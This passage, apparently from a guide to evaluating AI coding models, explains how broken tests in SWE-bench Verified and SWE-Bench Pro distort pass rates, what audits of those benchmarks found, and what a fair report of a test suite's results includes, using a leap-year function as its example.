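Such tests don't affect all models equally, because a model trained on the original fix may be able to supply the unstated detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. The false rejection rate is therefore lower for models that have memorised more, which is another reason not to apply one model's error rate to another.

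OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review followed by a researcher's judgement classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers classed 34.1% as such. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete work.

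Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, so the passed tasks must have included some broken ones. Weak tests can accept an incomplete solution, and a model can guess or remember an unstated requirement.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for overly strict tests. The models read each task and its tests, and flagged the task if both thought some reasonable correct solution would fail. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged task was only to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0".

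The researchers then had a model loosen the tests for flagged Verified tasks and re-graded 2,186 fixes that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, enough to raise the top 30 agents' scores by about 7 to 12 points. Some of those fixes may still be wrong, since 29% of failed fixes also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

*SWE-ABS* lowered scores on the same benchmark by an average of 14.6 points, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections may largely cancel. In the notation above, the raw pass rate exceeds the true share correct by (1 − c)a − cr, which is zero when the suite wrongly accepts as many functions as it wrongly rejects. The pass rate could then be about right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

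### What to report

A reader can't allow for any of these problems if the report gives only a percentage. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes what reviewers removed and which unstated details the tests require. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing a second score that takes the audit into account. Removing the flagged tasks raised the average score on all five of the audited benchmarks that had public leaderboard scores for each task.

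A single function needs a much shorter record. The table fills one in for the leap-year suite, with invented figures for the suite's errors.

| What to state | Leap-year example |
|---|---|
| Input domain | Whole Gregorian years from 1583 to 9999 |
| How the grader chose the inputs | By hand, to cover each part of the rule, both ends of the range and likely mistakes |
| Oracle | The calendar rule, checked by a person |
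| Tolerance | None; the output must match exactly |
| Number of inputs | 9 |
| Measured suite errors | Accepted 2 of 30 wrong functions from the same model; rejected 0 of 20 correct ones |
| Whether the tests were hidden | Yes, and the model got no feedback from them |

If the inputs were random, the report can include the upper bound on the failure rate. For a set of functions, it should also give the scoring rule, the number of attempts, and the raw pass rate alongside any corrected one.

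A fair report of a single test case would be: "The function correctly returned true for 2024, the only year tested, so its behaviour on other years, including century years, is unknown."

The report for the suite could be: "The function passed all 9 hidden test cases. We chose the cases by hand from the Gregorian years 1583 to 9999 and checked them exactly against the calendar rule. The same suite accepted 2 of 30 functions known to be wrong and rejected none of 20 correct ones."
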